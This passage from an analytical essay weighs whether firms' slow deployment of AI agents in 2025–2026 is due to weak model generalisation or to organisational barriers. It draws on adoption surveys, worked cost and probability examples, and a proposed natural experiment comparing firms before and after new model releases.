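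The three years also ended before the models of 2026 appeared. Executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and 2.3% in the United States. Gains so far varied by industry. British firms reported 0.8% in information and communications and 0.5% in professional and scientific services. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and also found that gains differed between sectors. Those executives expected gains to strengthen in 2026.

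### Adoption by industry and size

Official figures for the United States are far below 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, based on the Census Bureau's survey, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks and counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighting firms by employment raises their adoption rate to roughly 32% (JBizNews, 2026).

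The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. These figures are not safely comparable with those from earlier years because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function.

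Your AI Reference (2026) reports the Bureau's breakdown, in which the information sector led at 39.7%, followed by finance and insurance at 33.9%. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows agriculture, transport and construction behind, and manufacturing in the lower half. This order fits either explanation, because information firms work with text and code, which models handle well, but also employ programmers and keep digital records.

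Adoption was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Small and large firms can buy the same models, so this gap looks more like evidence of organisational barriers than of limits in the models. But it could arise even if large firms were no better at adopting AI, because they have more departments in which somebody might use it. If each department had an independent 18% chance of using AI, 18% of firms with one department would report using it, compared with 33% of firms with two and 45% of firms with three.

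### The case for blaming the organisation

The most persuasive version of the rival explanation accepts that models are improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect that to continue, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years.

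They state this as a founding thesis of their new research organisation, STABL, and offer no data comparing the two constraints. They also don't think models are good enough yet. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and when they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Their thesis is about how quickly society will change over many years, so it could be true even if weak generalisation is what limits a particular firm today.

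*The Deployment Wall* describes a global bank that built an impressive assistant for regulatory compliance in a weekend. The bank then spent nine months and about $2 million trying to connect it to access controls and old, separate data stores, and gave up. A better model would not have solved the access-control problem, because somebody would still have had to decide which employees could see which records. The case shows that integration can stop a project, but not that the model would have succeeded, because the assistant never reached daily use, where it would have faced the bank's real questions.

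Its other main argument is that AI developers themselves are paying for help with deployment. Anthropic has an alliance that covers about 470,000 users and 15,000 certified consultants, Google has a $750 million fund for its partners, and OpenAI has invested in a multibillion-dollar deployment company. The reasoning is that developers would simply release better models if those were all that customers needed. But developers also spend billions of dollars on computing for research, so they are evidently working on both constraints. Consultants also find out local rules that the model fails to discover, as agents often failed to in *FDE-Gym*, so one would expect a large demand for consultants under either explanation.

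The paper's author works at HCLTech, a technology services company, and based the framework on experience of such projects. That experience is relevant, but it comes from work with firms that had hired someone to solve deployment problems.

### Checks that exist because models fail

Some costs that firms call organisational arise because models make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a firm processes 10,000 documents a year. A check costs $6 and catches every error, while a missed error costs $200, so checking is worthwhile if more than 3% of documents contain errors. The firm's agent makes errors in 2% of familiar documents and 12% of unfamiliar ones. If a fifth of the documents are unfamiliar, the overall error rate is 4%. Staff can't tell in advance which documents are unfamiliar, so they check all of them, which costs $60,000 a year.

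If the agent's skill generalised, its error rate would be 2% on all the documents, and the firm would drop the checks and accept errors costing $40,000. A manager answering a survey would probably list the $60,000 as a governance or review cost, though the firm pays it only because the agent does badly on one document in five.

The same example also supports the other side. If staff learned to recognise the unfamiliar documents, they could check only those 2,000. That would cost $12,000, and errors in the rest would cost $32,000, for a total of $44,000. The firm would get four-fifths of the saving with its current model.

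Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the three people behind STABL, made part of this reply themselves in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They attribute slow adoption partly to how hard it is to anticipate, during testing, the conditions a system will meet in use. On that view, some of the delay they ascribe to institutions is a sensible response to generalisation failure.

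A model that coped well with unfamiliar cases would ease some of the six sources of friction listed in *The Deployment Wall*, but much of the work would remain. Governance would probably shrink the most, since much of it consists of watching for errors and passing doubtful cases to staff. Preparing data would take less effort if an agent could handle conflicting records as well as an experienced clerk. Security would improve in part, because hidden instructions in a document would be less likely to mislead the agent, but privacy law would still apply. Firms would still have to manage access rights, train staff and carry out most of the redesign of work, as they do when they hire people. Some checks would also remain even with an excellent model, just as banks require a second signature on large payments by trusted employees.

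### Why a ranked list can't identify the main constraint

Survey rankings show which obstacle bothers respondents most, but removing that obstacle may not increase deployment the most. Respondents also know only the obstacles they have reached. A firm held up by access rights has not yet seen how its agent handles a year of real cases, while the teams Pan and colleagues surveyed had already solved enough of the access problem to launch.

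Causes also interact, which is a harder problem. Suppose a project succeeds only if the model copes with the firm's cases (a 50% chance), engineers connect it to the firm's systems (40%) and staff adopt it (80%). The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16%. A perfect model would raise it to 32%, and perfect integration would raise it to 40%, so integration is the main bottleneck. But fixing both would raise it to 80%, a gain of 64 points, while the separate gains add up to only 40. The other 24 points depend on both fixes, so they can't correctly be credited to one cause.

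The order in which a firm fixes its problems also matters, because the perfect model adds 16 points in a firm that has not solved integration and 40 in one that has. Two honest managers could therefore install the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether models were holding them back.

*The Deployment Wall* has the same difficulty. It describes six stages that each stop some projects, and notes that moderate losses at every stage leave few survivors. If every stage stops the same share, 61% of the projects that reach each one must pass for 5% to survive all six. Removing any one stage would then raise survival to about 8%. The arithmetic reproduces the 5% without showing where the projects failed, and the paper labels its own stage-by-stage rates as illustrative.

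One way the paper proposes to test its framework is to check whether a platform's ease of integration is a better predictor of which projects reach production than its model's benchmark rank. But that test would miss a weakness shared by all the leading models. A more promising proposal is to compare firms that redesign their work with firms that don't, controlling for the quality of their models.

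### A comparison that could separate the causes

New models provide a natural experiment, because their release dates don't depend on any one customer. A researcher could compare firms before and after a better model arrives, provided that they kept their processes the same, and use similar firms that had to wait for the model as a control:

effect of the model = (change in firms that got it) − (change in firms that waited)

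Suppose the share of planned uses that are running rises from 20% to 32% in firms with the new model and from 20% to 25% in firms still waiting for it. The model accounts for 7 percentage points. If the researcher also helped a random half of the waiting firms to redesign their work, and their share rose to 35% instead of 25%, the redesign would account for 10 points. For improvements of that size, processes would then be limiting deployment more than the model.

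Such a study would still have to separate generalisation from a new model's other improvements. It could do this by testing the old and new models on each firm's familiar and unfamiliar cases. If generalisation was the constraint, deployment should rise most where performance on unfamiliar cases improved most. The study should also run for several months, because a new model may at first break the scaffolds that engineers built for the old one.

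No published study has done all of this. *FDE-Gym* comes closest to varying the causes separately, because it tested different models with and without an explanation of the customer's problem and its rules. For GPT-5.5 with only the sponsor's request, adding the explanation raised the score by more than switching to GPT-6 Astra would have, but by slightly less than switching to Opus 5.5 would have. Whether missing information or the model is the larger obstacle can therefore depend on how much better the next model is. However, the customers were simulated, and none had to retrain staff or get approval from a legal department.

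METR's two trials come closest to a before-and-after comparison with real people. AI slowed work down in the first trial, but ten of the same developers appeared to work faster with newer tools in the second. Their projects probably changed less than the models did, which suggests that the models were a large part of the problem. However, the later result could be due to chance, developers held back some of their tasks, and the trials measured speed rather than whether firms deployed AI.

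The closest evidence on firms comes from the British panel that Yotzov and colleagues used, in which the share using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year. New models arrived during those months, but managers also gained experience and competitors adopted AI, and there was no comparison group of firms that had to wait for the new models. The four national surveys were due to run twice a year from 2026. Adding questions about which model a firm uses, when it last switched and whether it has redesigned any work could provide much of the missing comparison.
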